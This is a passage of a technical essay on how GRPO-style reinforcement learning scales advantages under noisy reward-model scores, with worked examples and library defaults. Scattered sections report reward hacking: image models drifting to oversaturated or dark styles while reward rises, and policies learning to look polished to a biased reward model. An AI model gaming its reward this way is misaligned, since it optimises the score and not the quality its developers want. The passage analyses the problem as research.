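| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

GRPO's reward and its KL divergence from the starting model both rose quickly, whereas REINFORCE++ reached strong rewards with much less divergence. Hu, Liu and colleagues take GRPO's pattern as a sign of reward hacking. But GRPO's final benchmark score was just as high, so any hacking did not show up there. Larger effective steps could also cause faster divergence.

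The test provides little evidence about batch-level scaling with a group mean, because REINFORCE++ sampled only one response per prompt and so had no group to average. REINFORCE++ also changed the baseline, the number of responses and the placement of the KL penalty along with the scale. The comparison between GRPO and RLOO is more relevant, since both used four responses per prompt and only GRPO divided by the standard deviation. GRPO scored 2.2 points higher, but the two methods differ in other ways, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs.

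### When one scale fails

A single scale cannot correct for a reward model that spreads its scores more widely on some prompts than on others. In the earlier example, prompts D and E differed tenfold in spread but not in quality. Batch-level scaling leaves D with 99% of the squared advantage, as mean-only centring does.

A task whose scores vary widely can also shrink the advantages on all the others. Suppose every group in a batch has a standard deviation of 1, so S is 1. If a developer replaces a tenth of the prompts with a task whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, S rises to 3.3. Typical advantages on the original prompts fall from 1 to 0.3, and the new task accounts for 92% of the total squared advantage. *GoLongRL* avoids this by using a separate scale for each task, which works when the developer knows which prompts belong to which task.

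Batch-level scaling can give a single misjudged response a much larger advantage than per-group scaling does. In the earlier group where a reward model gave 9.1 to a response that deserved 1.1, per-group scaling limited that response's advantage to 2.53. In a batch of 128 groups whose scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.8, batch-level scaling would give it about 8.3. Hu, Liu and colleagues describe batch normalisation as robust to outliers, which is true of S itself, since one score among a thousand barely changes it, but not of the misjudged response's advantage. The *REINFORCE++* implementation also clips rewards to a fixed range, which would limit that advantage if the range were narrow enough.

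With noisy scores, the most serious weakness appears when most of the batch is nearly tied. The next table shows batches with different proportions of prompts like A and B.

| Prompts like B | S | Typical advantage on A | Typical advantage on B | Error's share of squared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 | 1.41 | 0.16 | 2% |
| 90% | 0.34 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.15 | 6.70 | 0.75 | 44% |
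| 100% | 0.11 | none | 1.00 | 80% |

In the last row, batch-level scaling matches per-group scaling, apart from sampling variation in each group's spread. Under mean-only centring, the typical advantage on B would stay at 0.11 in every row.

Late in training, the policy could produce responses that the reward model can hardly tell apart. With mean-only centring, the reward part of the update then shrinks, and any KL penalty increasingly holds the model in place. Batch-level scaling keeps the advantages at full size even as they reflect less of the difference in quality. The nearest experimental parallel is the instability on easy problems in *Tricks or Traps?*, although the small spread there came from correct answers, not from noisy scores. The difference between the two methods may be smaller in practice, because Adam partly cancels a slow decline in gradient size.

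### What training libraries do by default

Widely used libraries offer all three kinds of scaling, and the two most relevant here divide by the group's standard deviation by default. In TRL, Hugging Face's training library, the scale_rewards setting defaults to "group", according to the *GRPO Trainer* documentation as of mid-2026. The value "batch" still subtracts the group mean but divides by the batch's standard deviation, an option for which the documentation cites Lite PPO. False turns the division off. The documentation warns that without the division, the size of updates depends directly on the raw reward scale and on the mix of prompts in the batch.

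TRL's other defaults suit verifiable rewards. Its developers have dropped GRPO's length factor and set the KL coefficient to zero, citing studies of reasoning models. A user who uses a reward model and keeps the other defaults therefore gets full-size advantages even in groups whose scores are nearly tied, with no KL penalty.

The GRPO function in verl, an open-source library, also divides by default, with a δ of only 0.000001. The setting norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo can turn the division off. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* guide explains that reproducing Dr. GRPO also requires changing how the loss combines tokens and disabling the KL loss.

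verl implements batch-level scaling in a separate function, reinforce_plus_plus_baseline. It subtracts the group mean, copies each response's advantage to all its tokens, and then standardises over the tokens in the batch. Long responses therefore count more towards both the mean and the standard deviation, and the mean may not be zero. Suppose one prompt has a 1,000-token response with a centred score of +1 and a 500-token response with −1, while a nearly tied prompt has two 750-token responses with +0.1 and −0.1. The mean over tokens is 0.17, so after standardising, both responses to the nearly tied prompt get negative advantages, −0.10 and −0.39. This shift tends to average out over training, but in any one batch it can be larger than the small differences that batch-level scaling is meant to preserve.

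The same algorithm name can refer to different normalization settings. *DeepSeekMath* computes both the mean and the standard deviation within the group for GRPO, but the *grpo series* page in the documentation for AReaL, another training library, lists "batch" for both in its advantage settings. The page lists a group mean and a batch standard deviation for Lite PPO, and a group mean and no standard deviation for Dr. GRPO.

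Nearly tied groups may also not show up in the usual training logs. TRL reports the fraction of samples whose group has a standard deviation of exactly zero. With a reward model, this fraction will stay close to zero even when the responses are very similar. TRL's overall measure of reward spread covers the whole batch, so differences between prompts can keep it high even when the scores within most groups are close. To find nearly tied groups, a developer has to record each group's standard deviation separately.

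## The case for changing the scores or weighting the groups

Every scaling method discussed so far multiplies all the centred scores in a group by the same positive number. This changes how much the group counts, but it cannot correct a wrong ranking. Some researchers therefore try to improve the scores or give less weight to groups whose scores look unreliable.

### Illusory advantage in image generation

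*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a study of text-to-image models, which developers also train with GRPO. The model generates several images for each prompt, and a reward model scores each image separately. The scores are often very close together, and dividing by their standard deviation turns these small differences into full-size advantages. Wang and colleagues call this "illusory advantage".

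Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, they write a group's gradient as

(1/s) × (the gradient computed from the centred scores)

and conclude that its size is proportional to 1/s. That would hold only if the centred scores stayed the same, but in a nearly tied group they shrink along with s.

Wang and colleagues argue that shrinking or clipping the advantages reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because training still rewards any increase in an unreliable score. Rescaling can still help a lot when a batch also contains reliable groups. For example, leaving out the division helped a lot in the earlier batch of prompts A and B.

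Their method, Pref-GRPO, replaces the scores with win rates. A second model compares every pair of images in the group and picks the better one. The reward for image i is

w_i = (number of comparisons that image i wins) / (G − 1)

Pref-GRPO then subtracts the mean win rate and divides by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, which raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

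Wang and colleagues trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with groups of eight images. They compared Pref-GRPO with GRPO runs that scored each image separately, using HPSv2, a model of human preferences between images; CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text; and UnifiedReward, a more general reward model. Two benchmarks, GenEval and their own UniGenBench, test whether images contain what the prompt asked for. ImageReward and Aesthetic are automatic measures of image quality that were not used in training.

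| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.8 | 64.9 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise win rates (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 | 70.5 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

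Pref-GRPO did best on every measure. Its largest gains over UnifiedReward scores were in rendering text (12.7 points) and logical reasoning (12.0 points).

The runs with separate scores also showed signs of reward hacking. Under HPSv2, the images became badly oversaturated from about step 160 while the reward kept rising. Under UnifiedReward, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. The two quality measures in the table rose in every run despite these problems, so the evidence for hacking comes mainly from looking at the images.

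Wang and colleagues point out that HPSv2 had the narrower spread within groups and led to hacking sooner, as their explanation predicts. But the two reward models differ in other ways, and no run kept the scores while removing the division. The experiments therefore show that GRPO with these reward models led to hacking, but not how much the division contributed.

### What win rates change

The fifth row of the table helps separate the effect of using win rates from the effect of using a pairwise judge. In that run, Wang and colleagues kept the UnifiedReward scores but turned them into win rates, counting the higher-scoring image in each pair as the winner. This raised the UniGenBench result by 0.7 points, and switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.1.

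The first gain was probably small because win rates computed from scores are just ranks. If no scores tie, the win rates in a group of eight are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however close the scores were. Their standard deviation is always 0.33, so the best image always gets an advantage of 1.53 after the division. A nearly tied group therefore counts as much as any other, as it does under ordinary per-group scaling. The division cancels the larger variance of win rates, which Wang and colleagues list as a benefit.

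Ranks do change how advantages are distributed within a group. One image with an extreme score can no longer receive an advantage of 2.65, the maximum for a group of eight. This may be why the run with converted scores showed much less of the dark style. Wang and colleagues conclude from this run that relative comparison is the key stabilising factor. The images support that conclusion better than the benchmark results do.

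Win rates from a pairwise judge behave differently, because the judge can contradict itself. Suppose eight images are equally good and the judge decides each comparison by a coin flip. Each image's number of wins then has a variance of 7/4, so the win rates have a standard deviation of

√(7/4) / 7 ≈ 0.19

The division turns this into full-size advantages that are entirely due to chance. If Pref-GRPO only subtracted the mean, this group would have a third of the mean squared advantage of a group that the judge ranked consistently, whose win rates have a standard deviation of 0.33. So the spread of pairwise win rates contains some information about reliability, and the division removes it. But a judge that consistently preferred an irrelevant feature, such as brightness, would produce the full spread of 0.33 among equally good images even without the division.

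The benefit of Pref-GRPO therefore depends on pairwise judgments being more accurate than separate scores. There is reason to expect this, because the judge receives both images at once and each win rate combines seven comparisons, so independent errors partly cancel. The 5.1-point gain also supports it, but some of that gain may come from the change of model rather than the form of judgment, since the pairwise judge was UnifiedReward-Think and the separate scores came from UnifiedReward.

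Averaging over seven comparisons does not make a judge reliable if it is barely better than chance. Suppose the images have a true order and the judge gets each comparison right with the same probability, independently of the others. The table shows the share of the variance in win rates that would then come from the true order.

| Comparisons judged correctly | Share of variance from the true order |
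|---|---|
| 90% | 84% |
| 70% | 36% |
| 60% | 11% |
| 50% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues tested robustness by randomly flipping 10% of the comparisons during training. The UniGenBench result fell from 69.5 to 67.9, still well above every run with separate scores. This test spreads the extra errors evenly over all comparisons, but a real judge probably makes more of its mistakes on images of similar quality, so its accuracy in nearly tied groups could be much lower than its average.

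Close comparisons can be hard to judge, as in an experiment on jokes. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) asked three people to choose the funnier joke in 60 pairs, most of them pairs of good jokes. Their language model judge agreed with the majority on 58.3% of the pairs. Ajayi and Mitra call this well above chance, but with 60 pairs it is only about 1.3 standard errors above 50%. All three people agreed on 31.7% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had all guessed. When people hardly agree on which response is better, it is unclear what it would mean for a judge to be more accurate.

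### What ranks leave out

*HumorGen* also tested ranks directly. For each short prompt, such as a news headline, the researchers generated 24 jokes and rated them by having a language model compare them in pairs. The top four ratings for one headline were 1053.4, 1053.3, 1053.1 and 1019.2. The first three are practically tied and the fourth is clearly behind, but ranks space all four equally.

Ajayi and Mitra trained one model with standardised ratings and another with ranks spaced evenly from 1 to −1. In later comparisons of the models' jokes, the first was rated 1,093 overall and the second 955. Ajayi and Mitra conclude that ranks discard useful information about how much better one joke is than another. However, using ranks instead of ratings made almost no difference when the models wrote out their reasoning before the joke. Those models were rated 957 and 950.

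This training also differed from ordinary GRPO because it used a fixed collection of jokes and turned the advantages into positive weights for imitating them, so it never directly lowered a bad joke's probability. The ranks also had a standard deviation of 0.6, compared with 1 for the standardised ratings, which made the weights more even. The experiment is a reason to be cautious about ranks, but it does not show how they would perform in GRPO.

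### Filtering and super-linear shaping

A simpler response is to skip groups whose scores barely differ. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* recommends filtering out prompts with low reward variance, though it leaves testing this to future work. The recommendation follows from a formula for the expected GRPO advantage when the reward itself is uncertain:

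((G − 1)/G) × Σ_j p_j (r_j − η_j) / (σ_j + δ)

The paper splits the possible rewards into ranges. p_j is the probability that the true reward falls in range j, r_j is the image's reward in that case, η_j is the average reward of the policy's images, and σ_j is the expected standard deviation of the group. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation puts σ_j + δ in the denominator, which gives extra weight to cases in which the rewards vary little, as in the forecasting result of Ye and colleagues.

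The formula identifies the distortion, but it does not show that filtering is the best remedy. A filter needs a cutoff, and a small group's standard deviation is a poor guide to which side of the cutoff the group should fall on. Suppose scoring error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and all scores are normally distributed. The cutoff must be about 0.13 to remove 95% of groups of eight whose responses are equally good, but it would also remove 57% of the groups in which true quality accounts for half of the variance. The groups of equally good responses that pass the filter are those whose errors happened to be largest, and per-group scaling would give each of them full weight.

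Instead of filtering, *Power Reinforcement Post-Training* changes the centred scores to

A_i = sign(r_i − m) × |r_i − m|^(1 + γ)

and then divides by a standard deviation taken over the batch. With γ above 0, small differences shrink more than large ones. At γ = 1, for example, the ninefold difference in spread between prompts A and B becomes about 80-fold. On GenEval, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.66 before training, 0.54 after GRPO with per-group scaling and 0.67 after training with this method. The method changed both the shape of the advantages and the scale, so the result does not show which of the two helped.

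Super-linear shaping assumes that large score differences are more trustworthy than small ones. When one response gets a wildly wrong score, that assumption fails, and the method enlarges the error more than anything else in the batch. The assumption also fails when the reward model spreads its scores more widely on some prompts than on others, even though the responses differ equally in quality. In the earlier example of prompts D and E, squaring would turn a tenfold difference in spread into a hundredfold one.

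### The weight that follows from the error model

The split of each score into quality and error gives a more principled answer. Suppose we want to estimate how far a response's true quality lies from its group's average, f_i − f̄, by multiplying its centred score by a weight w. If errors are unrelated to quality, the expected squared mistake is proportional to

w²(Var(f) + t²) − 2w Var(f) + Var(f)

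Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = Var(f) / (Var(f) + t²)

which is the group's reliability. The best estimate of this kind is therefore reliability times the centred score. For prompt A the weight is 0.99, and for the nearly tied prompt B it is 0.20. Per-group scaling does the opposite, multiplying A's centred scores by about 1 and B's by 8.9.

The next table shows error's share of the total squared advantage for batches with different proportions of prompts like A and B.

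| Prompts like B | Per-group scaling | Mean-only centring | Weighting by reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 2% | 1% |
| 90% | 72% | 9% | 1% |
| 99% | 79% | 44% | 5% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Weighting by reliability helps most when all but a few groups are nearly tied. When every group is equally unreliable, the weighting only makes all the updates smaller. This can still be useful, because a KL penalty then keeps the model closer to its starting point.

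However, the weighting also shrinks the signal from real differences in quality. On prompt B, a response whose quality is one standard deviation above average has an expected advantage of 0.05 under mean-only centring, but only 0.01 after weighting. If errors are random and training is long, the errors largely cancel across prompts, and mean-only centring follows the gradient of average quality. Weighting by reliability follows a different gradient, which gives less weight to prompts where quality varies little. The weighting therefore makes most sense when there are too few updates for the errors to cancel, either because training is short or because the errors are large.

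Systematic errors strengthen the case for weighting because they do not cancel. They also complicate the formula because they may be related to quality, in which case the best weight is Cov(f, r) / Var(r), where f is quality and r is the score. This weight can be negative if a reward model gives long answers higher scores on a prompt for which short ones are better. Training on those scores would then make the responses worse, however small the advantages are.

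### Estimating the scoring error

A program cannot calculate reliability from the scores alone, because a group's variance shows only the sum of Var(f) and t². If t² is known from elsewhere, a simple estimate of reliability is

1 − t²/v, or 0 if this is negative

where v is the variance of the group's scores, calculated by dividing by G − 1 instead of G. This estimate is rough for small groups. With normally distributed errors, eight equally good responses would still get a positive weight about 43% of the time, because v exceeds t² by chance. Averaging v over several groups for the same prompt, or for similar prompts, would make the estimate steadier.

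The most direct way to estimate t² is to compare the scores with reliable judgments of quality for a sample of responses. A developer could have several people rate each of the policy's responses to a few hundred prompts, put the ratings on the same scale as the scores, and measure how much the centred scores differ from the centred ratings. Disagreement among the raters would add to these differences, so the developer would have to subtract its contribution. The sample should come from the policy during training, since a reward model may make larger errors on responses unlike those it learned from.

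A cheaper option is to score each response with several reward models and measure how much they disagree. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) note in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that other researchers have used ensembles of reward models to represent uncertainty. Disagreement doesn't reveal errors that the models share, so if they all preferred confident or long answers, that preference would look like true quality. The value of t² may also differ between kinds of prompt, and a single average would then give too much weight to the prompts with the largest errors.

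### S-GRPO

Two methods already adjust GRPO for noisy rewards, although both assume that the true reward is 0 or 1 and that noise sometimes flips it. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, were concerned about correct answers that follow from faulty reasoning. Their method, S-GRPO, assumes that every reward has the same probability p of being flipped. If a fraction q of the group's rewards are 1, the estimated true fraction is

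u = (q − p) / (1 − 2p)

limited to between 0 and 1. S-GRPO keeps the division by the standard deviation and then multiplies the group's advantages by

w = (1 − 2p) × √(u(1 − u)) / √(q(1 − q))

This weight equals the correlation between observed and true rewards. It minimises the expected squared difference between the weighted advantages and the advantages that the true rewards would have produced.

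With p = 0.1 and groups of eight, the weight w is 0.80 when four responses are correct and 0.42 when only one is. A single success among eight attempts is more likely to be a scoring mistake, so it counts for less. At p = 0.15, the weight for such a group is zero. Under the group-standard-deviation identity of Bay and Yearick, the weights for p = 0.1 give a group with one correct response 35% of the multiplier of an evenly split group, compared with 66% under standard GRPO and 44% under mean-only centring. S-GRPO therefore favours balanced groups more strongly than either.

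Shen and colleagues trained three models on 8,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 46.3 | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |

They reran Dr. GRPO only for the smallest model and took the other two results from earlier work. The results from their own runs average the three best checkpoints of each run, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would in practice. They also tried several values of p for S-GRPO and chose one for each model size, which gave it a further advantage.

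When the researchers randomly flipped 20% of the rewards, standard GRPO made no meaningful progress in 100 steps, while S-GRPO continued to learn. By contrast, in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions lost only about four points. The short training run may explain part of the difference, since random errors mostly slow learning.

### Noise-corrected GRPO

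El Mansouri and colleagues allow false acceptances and false rejections to have different rates, a and b. They replace each observed reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

which equals the true reward on average. Standard GRPO's own centring and division would cancel this correction, so the method also changes the denominator. It takes the variance of the corrected rewards, subtracts the part that the flips are expected to add, and divides by the square root of what remains.

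To estimate a and b, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training questions and altered half of the correct answers, for instance by changing numbers. They counted how often each reward model accepted the altered answers and rejected the correct ones. On GSM8K, one reward model accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of the correct ones, while another accepted 2.0% and rejected 39.2%. Because the wrong answers were edited copies of correct solutions, the reward models may accept the policy's own mistakes at different rates.

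The largest reported gain came from the mean-only version of the method, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With the second reward model, Llama-3.2-1B reached 59.2% on GSM8K with the correction and 52.5% without it. But the experiments used a single pair of error rates for all prompts, so in this version the correction multiplies every advantage by the same constant, here 1/(1 − 0.020 − 0.392), or about 1.7. A higher learning rate or a weaker KL penalty would have a similar effect.

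One of the tests with artificial noise supports this reading. The same language model reached 65.7% when trained on perfect rewards, 59.8% on noisy rewards and 71.0% on corrected noisy rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also act as regularisation. A simpler explanation is that the original settings made the updates too small, even for perfect rewards.

Dividing by a corrected standard deviation does more than rescale the whole batch. The researchers compared this version with ordinary GRPO and with a version that corrects the rewards but still divides by their ordinary standard deviation, using GSM8K and the language model Qwen3-0.6B.

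| Reward model | Ordinary GRPO | Corrected rewards only | Corrected rewards and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

The full method did best in both rows, beating ordinary GRPO by about 2.7 points. The first two columns should be nearly equal, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels a correction applied only to the rewards, but in the first row they differ by 3.7 points. If that difference came from chance variation between runs, the variation is larger than the gains.

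### From flipped rewards to continuous scores

El Mansouri and colleagues used learned reward models, but they converted every score to 0 or 1 with a threshold before applying the correction. This removes most groups whose scores are nearly tied, because eight similar scores usually fall on the same side of the threshold and produce no update. But if two scores fall on opposite sides, a gap of 0.01 between them becomes a gap of 1. Using one threshold also assumes that a score means the same thing on every prompt. This assumption is reasonable for a model trained to recognise correct answers, but not for one trained on preferences, whose scores have an arbitrary offset on each prompt.

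A developer using continuous scores directly would replace the flip rates with the error variance t². Random error that averages zero does not bias the centred scores, so the numerator would need no correction and only the multiplier for each group would change. The table applies the reasoning behind each method to prompts A and B, assuming that t² is known.

| Method | Multiplier | On A | On B | Error's share |
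|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by reliability | reliability | 0.99 | 0.20 | 1% |
| Mean-only centring | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| S-GRPO | √reliability / s | 0.99 | 4.0 | 14% |
| Standard GRPO | 1 / s | 0.995 | 8.9 | 40% |
| Noise-corrected GRPO | 1 / √(s² − t²) | 1 | 20 | 67% |

S-GRPO and the full version of Noise-corrected GRPO thus change the advantages in opposite directions. Noise-corrected GRPO enlarges the scores on prompt B to make up for the part of the spread that is error, so that the average advantage equals the one perfect rewards would give, but this also enlarges the error. S-GRPO minimises the expected squared error in the advantages, which requires smaller advantages where the scores are less reliable.

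The two methods can treat the same group very differently. With the error rates of 21.6% and 32.4%, El Mansouri and colleagues' subtraction leaves a negative variance for any group of eight with exactly one accepted response. The program then uses a small positive minimum instead, and the size of the advantages depends on that minimum. S-GRPO with p = 0.2 would give the same group no weight.

S-GRPO also differs from weighting by reliability because it estimates each response's quality relative to the spread of quality in its own group. Prompt B therefore keeps substantial influence even though its responses differ little. This is appropriate if the reward model has compressed real differences between those responses, as in the argument for dividing when scores have different scales. If the responses really are almost equally good, weighting by reliability better estimates how much to reinforce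 each one.

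## How far a small score gap can be trusted

The weight a nearly tied group deserves depends on what its small score gaps mean. One way to interpret a gap is to convert it into a predicted preference with the Bradley-Terry formula, as the table does for groups of two responses.

| Score gap | People who prefer the higher-scoring response | Mean-only advantages | Advantages after division |
|---|---|---|---|
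| 0.05 | 51.2% | ±0.025 | ±1 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | ±0.05 | ±1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | ±0.5 | ±1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | ±1.5 | ±1 |

Suppose training makes a model switch from the lower-scoring response to the higher-scoring one. Against the old response, the new one wins 1.2 percentage points more often than chance if the score gap is 0.05, and 23 points more often if the gap is 1. The larger gap therefore raises the win rate above chance by about 18 times as much. Mean-only centring gives it 20 times the weight, which is close, while dividing by the standard deviation gives both gaps the same weight. For large gaps, mean-only centring gives too much weight. A gap of 3 raises the win rate about twice as much as a gap of 1 but gets three times the weight.

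This reasoning depends on the scores being calibrated, meaning that people prefer the higher-scoring response in about 51% of comparisons when the gap is 0.05. The two responses in a pair can still differ in quality. For example, people might prefer the higher-scoring response 90% of the time in half of those pairs and 12.5% of the time in the other half. But the scores can't be used to tell which half a pair belongs to, so the expected gain from favoring the higher-scoring response is still tiny.

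If the scores are calibrated, a small gap should produce a small update. Dividing by the standard deviation helps only if the scores are miscalibrated so that real differences are compressed into a narrow range on some prompts. Checking this takes many comparisons when the gap is small. Telling a 51.2% preference from an even split by two standard errors takes about 6,400, while a gap of 1 takes about 19. A developer can pool pairs with similar gaps, but this tests calibration only on average over many prompts.

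### Why responses score alike

Responses may score alike because they are equally good, because the reward model misses a difference between them, or because they are almost the same text. Dividing by a small standard deviation widens the gaps between them, and the effect of this depends on why the scores were close.

If the responses are equally good, preferring one of them cannot improve quality, and it makes the policy's responses less varied. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score, so if the prompt comes up again, training favours the same answer again. If the reward model has the same preference across prompts, such as for a particular style, training also changes how the policy responds to other prompts.

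Missing a real difference between answers can be more harmful, but the policy may still learn from that difference. Suppose one of two proofs contains a subtle mistake, and the reward model scores the sound proof higher only 55% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every such pair a full-size update, and 45% of these updates reinforce the flawed proof. Over 1,000 pairs, however, updates favoring the sound proof outnumber the others by 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. A long run could therefore learn from differences that the reward model barely detects, and the division would speed this up. This works only if the reward model's errors are random. If its scores depend on how polished a proof looks, the policy will learn to make its proofs look polished.

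When responses are nearly identical, most of the update cancels because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If all the responses begin with the same 50 tokens, for example, the updates from those tokens cancel, apart from a small remainder when GRPO's length factor differs between responses. The update then comes mainly from the tokens that differ, such as "but" in one response and "however" in another. Training may make one of these words much more likely, which does little harm unless the reward model consistently scores one wording higher. However, changing a digit or dropping "not" can make a correct answer wrong, and if the scores barely change, they don't reflect a large difference in quality.

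### Accuracy when the gap is small

Small gaps can carry useful information. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on feedback users gave during ordinary conversations with chatbots. The scores run from 1 to 4. On RM-Bench Normal, a test in which one response in each pair is known to be better, the reward model chose correctly in 87% of pairs with a gap above 0.2, which were about half of all pairs. Overall accuracy was 77.0% for the smaller model and 78.4% for the larger one, so accuracy on the half with smaller gaps must have been about 67% to 70%.

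If those pairs were groups of two, 100 small gaps would push the policy in the right direction about 68 times and in the wrong direction 32 times, a net gain of 36. The net gain from 100 larger gaps would be 74, so a small gap would be worth about half as much as a large one. Dividing by the standard deviation would give both the same weight. Subtracting only the mean would weight them by size, which could undervalue the smallest gaps.

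Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the higher-scoring response is better 68% of the time when the score gap is about 0.8. WildReward uses a different training objective, so its scores are not log odds. A gap below 0.2 on its scale can identify the better response as reliably as a much larger gap on another reward model's scale.

Peng and colleagues also measured calibration by fitting a formula that converts score gaps into probabilities on half of the pairs and testing it on the other half. The predicted probabilities differed from actual accuracy by an average of 2.76 percentage points for WildReward and 8.81 points for ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preference data. ArmoRM's error is much larger than the 1.2 points above chance that a gap of 0.05 implies under Bradley-Terry.

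These results probably overstate how well reward models handle nearly tied groups, because one response in every test pair is better than the other. Accuracy also falls when style or length favours the worse response. On RM-Bench Hard, which tests for this, eight conventional reward models scored the better response higher only 42% to 63% of the time, while WildReward did so about 70% of the time.

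Razin and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark's prompts and responses may be misleading, because during training the model scores only responses from the current policy.

### How reward models score equally good answers

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wrote 102 questions for the Ties section of *RewardBench 2*, each with one or more correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Ties tests whether a model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. The leading reward models and language model judges scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 on Ties.

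The combined score weights the second condition at only 40%, so it can hide frequent failures of that condition. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the conditions separately for four public reward models. It also reports specificity, the share of equally good pairs whose scores lie within about a tenth of the prompt's overall spread. All figures in the table are percentages.

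| Reward model | All correct answers above all wrong ones | Gap to wrong answers exceeds gap among correct ones | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.0 | 52.0 | 42.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 88.2 | 46.1 | 45.2 |
| GRM | 83.3 | 44.1 | 41.4 |
| ArmoRM | 68.6 | 20.6 | 35.4 |

Skywork V1 almost always scored correct answers above wrong ones. But on 48% of the questions, the spread among its scores for correct answers was at least as large as the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The specificity figures are calculated as if all wrong answers to a question were equally bad, which may make the reward models look somewhat worse than they are.

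However, the overall spread in this test includes the gap between right and wrong answers. In a GRPO group with only correct answers, the spread comes entirely from differences among those answers, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences up to a standard deviation of 1.

Equally good answers can get very different scores. One of the paper's examples asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019 and counts six singles and doubles champions as correct. Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both are correct. It gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer, −18.8, slightly above Farah.

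In a group with Djokovic, Farah and three of the other winners (who scored −1.7, −8.2 and −15.4), mean-only centring would give Djokovic an advantage of 7.9 and Farah −10.1, while per-group scaling would give them 1.1 and −1.4. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the influence of scoring error here because the error is much larger than 1. Mean-only centring protects against error only when equally good responses get similar scores.

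Viswanathan and colleagues used 13 prompts, which they wrote and labelled by hand, to choose how far apart two scores from each reward model could be and still count as equal. For both Skywork models, this threshold was 10 points, a gap at which the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the higher-scoring response would be preferred 99.995% of the time. It would therefore be a mistake to treat gaps between these scores as log odds, at least on questions with several correct answers.

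### Scoring the same response twice

Another way to measure scoring error is to train the same reward model several times. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, fine-tuned ten reward models from a 2-billion-parameter model, using the same preference data and settings. When the ten models scored the same correct answer to a question about who created Superman, their scores varied widely. The researchers attribute such disagreement partly to limited preference data and partly to randomness in training.

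Some of this disagreement may come from offsets that shift all the scores for a prompt together, which centring removes. The rest makes small gaps unstable. If this remaining disagreement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for each response, and is independent between responses, the gap between two responses would vary between reward models with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Retraining the reward model would then reverse a gap that averages 1 across reward models about 24% of the time, and a gap that averages 0.1 about 47% of the time.

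Language model judges can also give different scores to the same content. Zheng and colleagues made 55 versions of each of 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people, changing the wording, order or formatting but not the itinerary or its quality. Three judges scored every version from 1 to 10 and scored the original five times. The table gives the variance of their scores for plans of medium and high quality.

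| Travellers | Same text scored again | Same plan presented differently |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 1.10 |

Scoring the same text repeatedly misses much of the error. Gemini-3-Flash always gave the same text the same score, but the variance of its scores across versions of a plan reached 1.72. In one case, changing the order in which a plan discussed its three travellers moved Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores for different orders of the same plan ranged from 3.5 to 8.3.

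The variance also depends on the scoring method. For plans with eight travellers, it fell from 1.57 to 0.82 when Gemini scored fixed aspects of a plan separately, but rose to 2.22 with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Plans that have to balance several people's wishes are probably harder to score than most responses, so the variance may be lower in ordinary chat.

### The chance that an advantage has the wrong sign

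Scoring error does the most damage when it turns a good response's advantage negative or a poor response's advantage positive. Suppose the true quality of response i differs from its group's average by d. Its centred score is

d + (e_i − ē)

where e_i is its scoring error and ē is the group's average error. Since ē includes e_i, the error part equals (1 − 1/G)e_i minus 1/G times the sum of the other errors. If the errors are independent and each has variance t², the variance of the error part is

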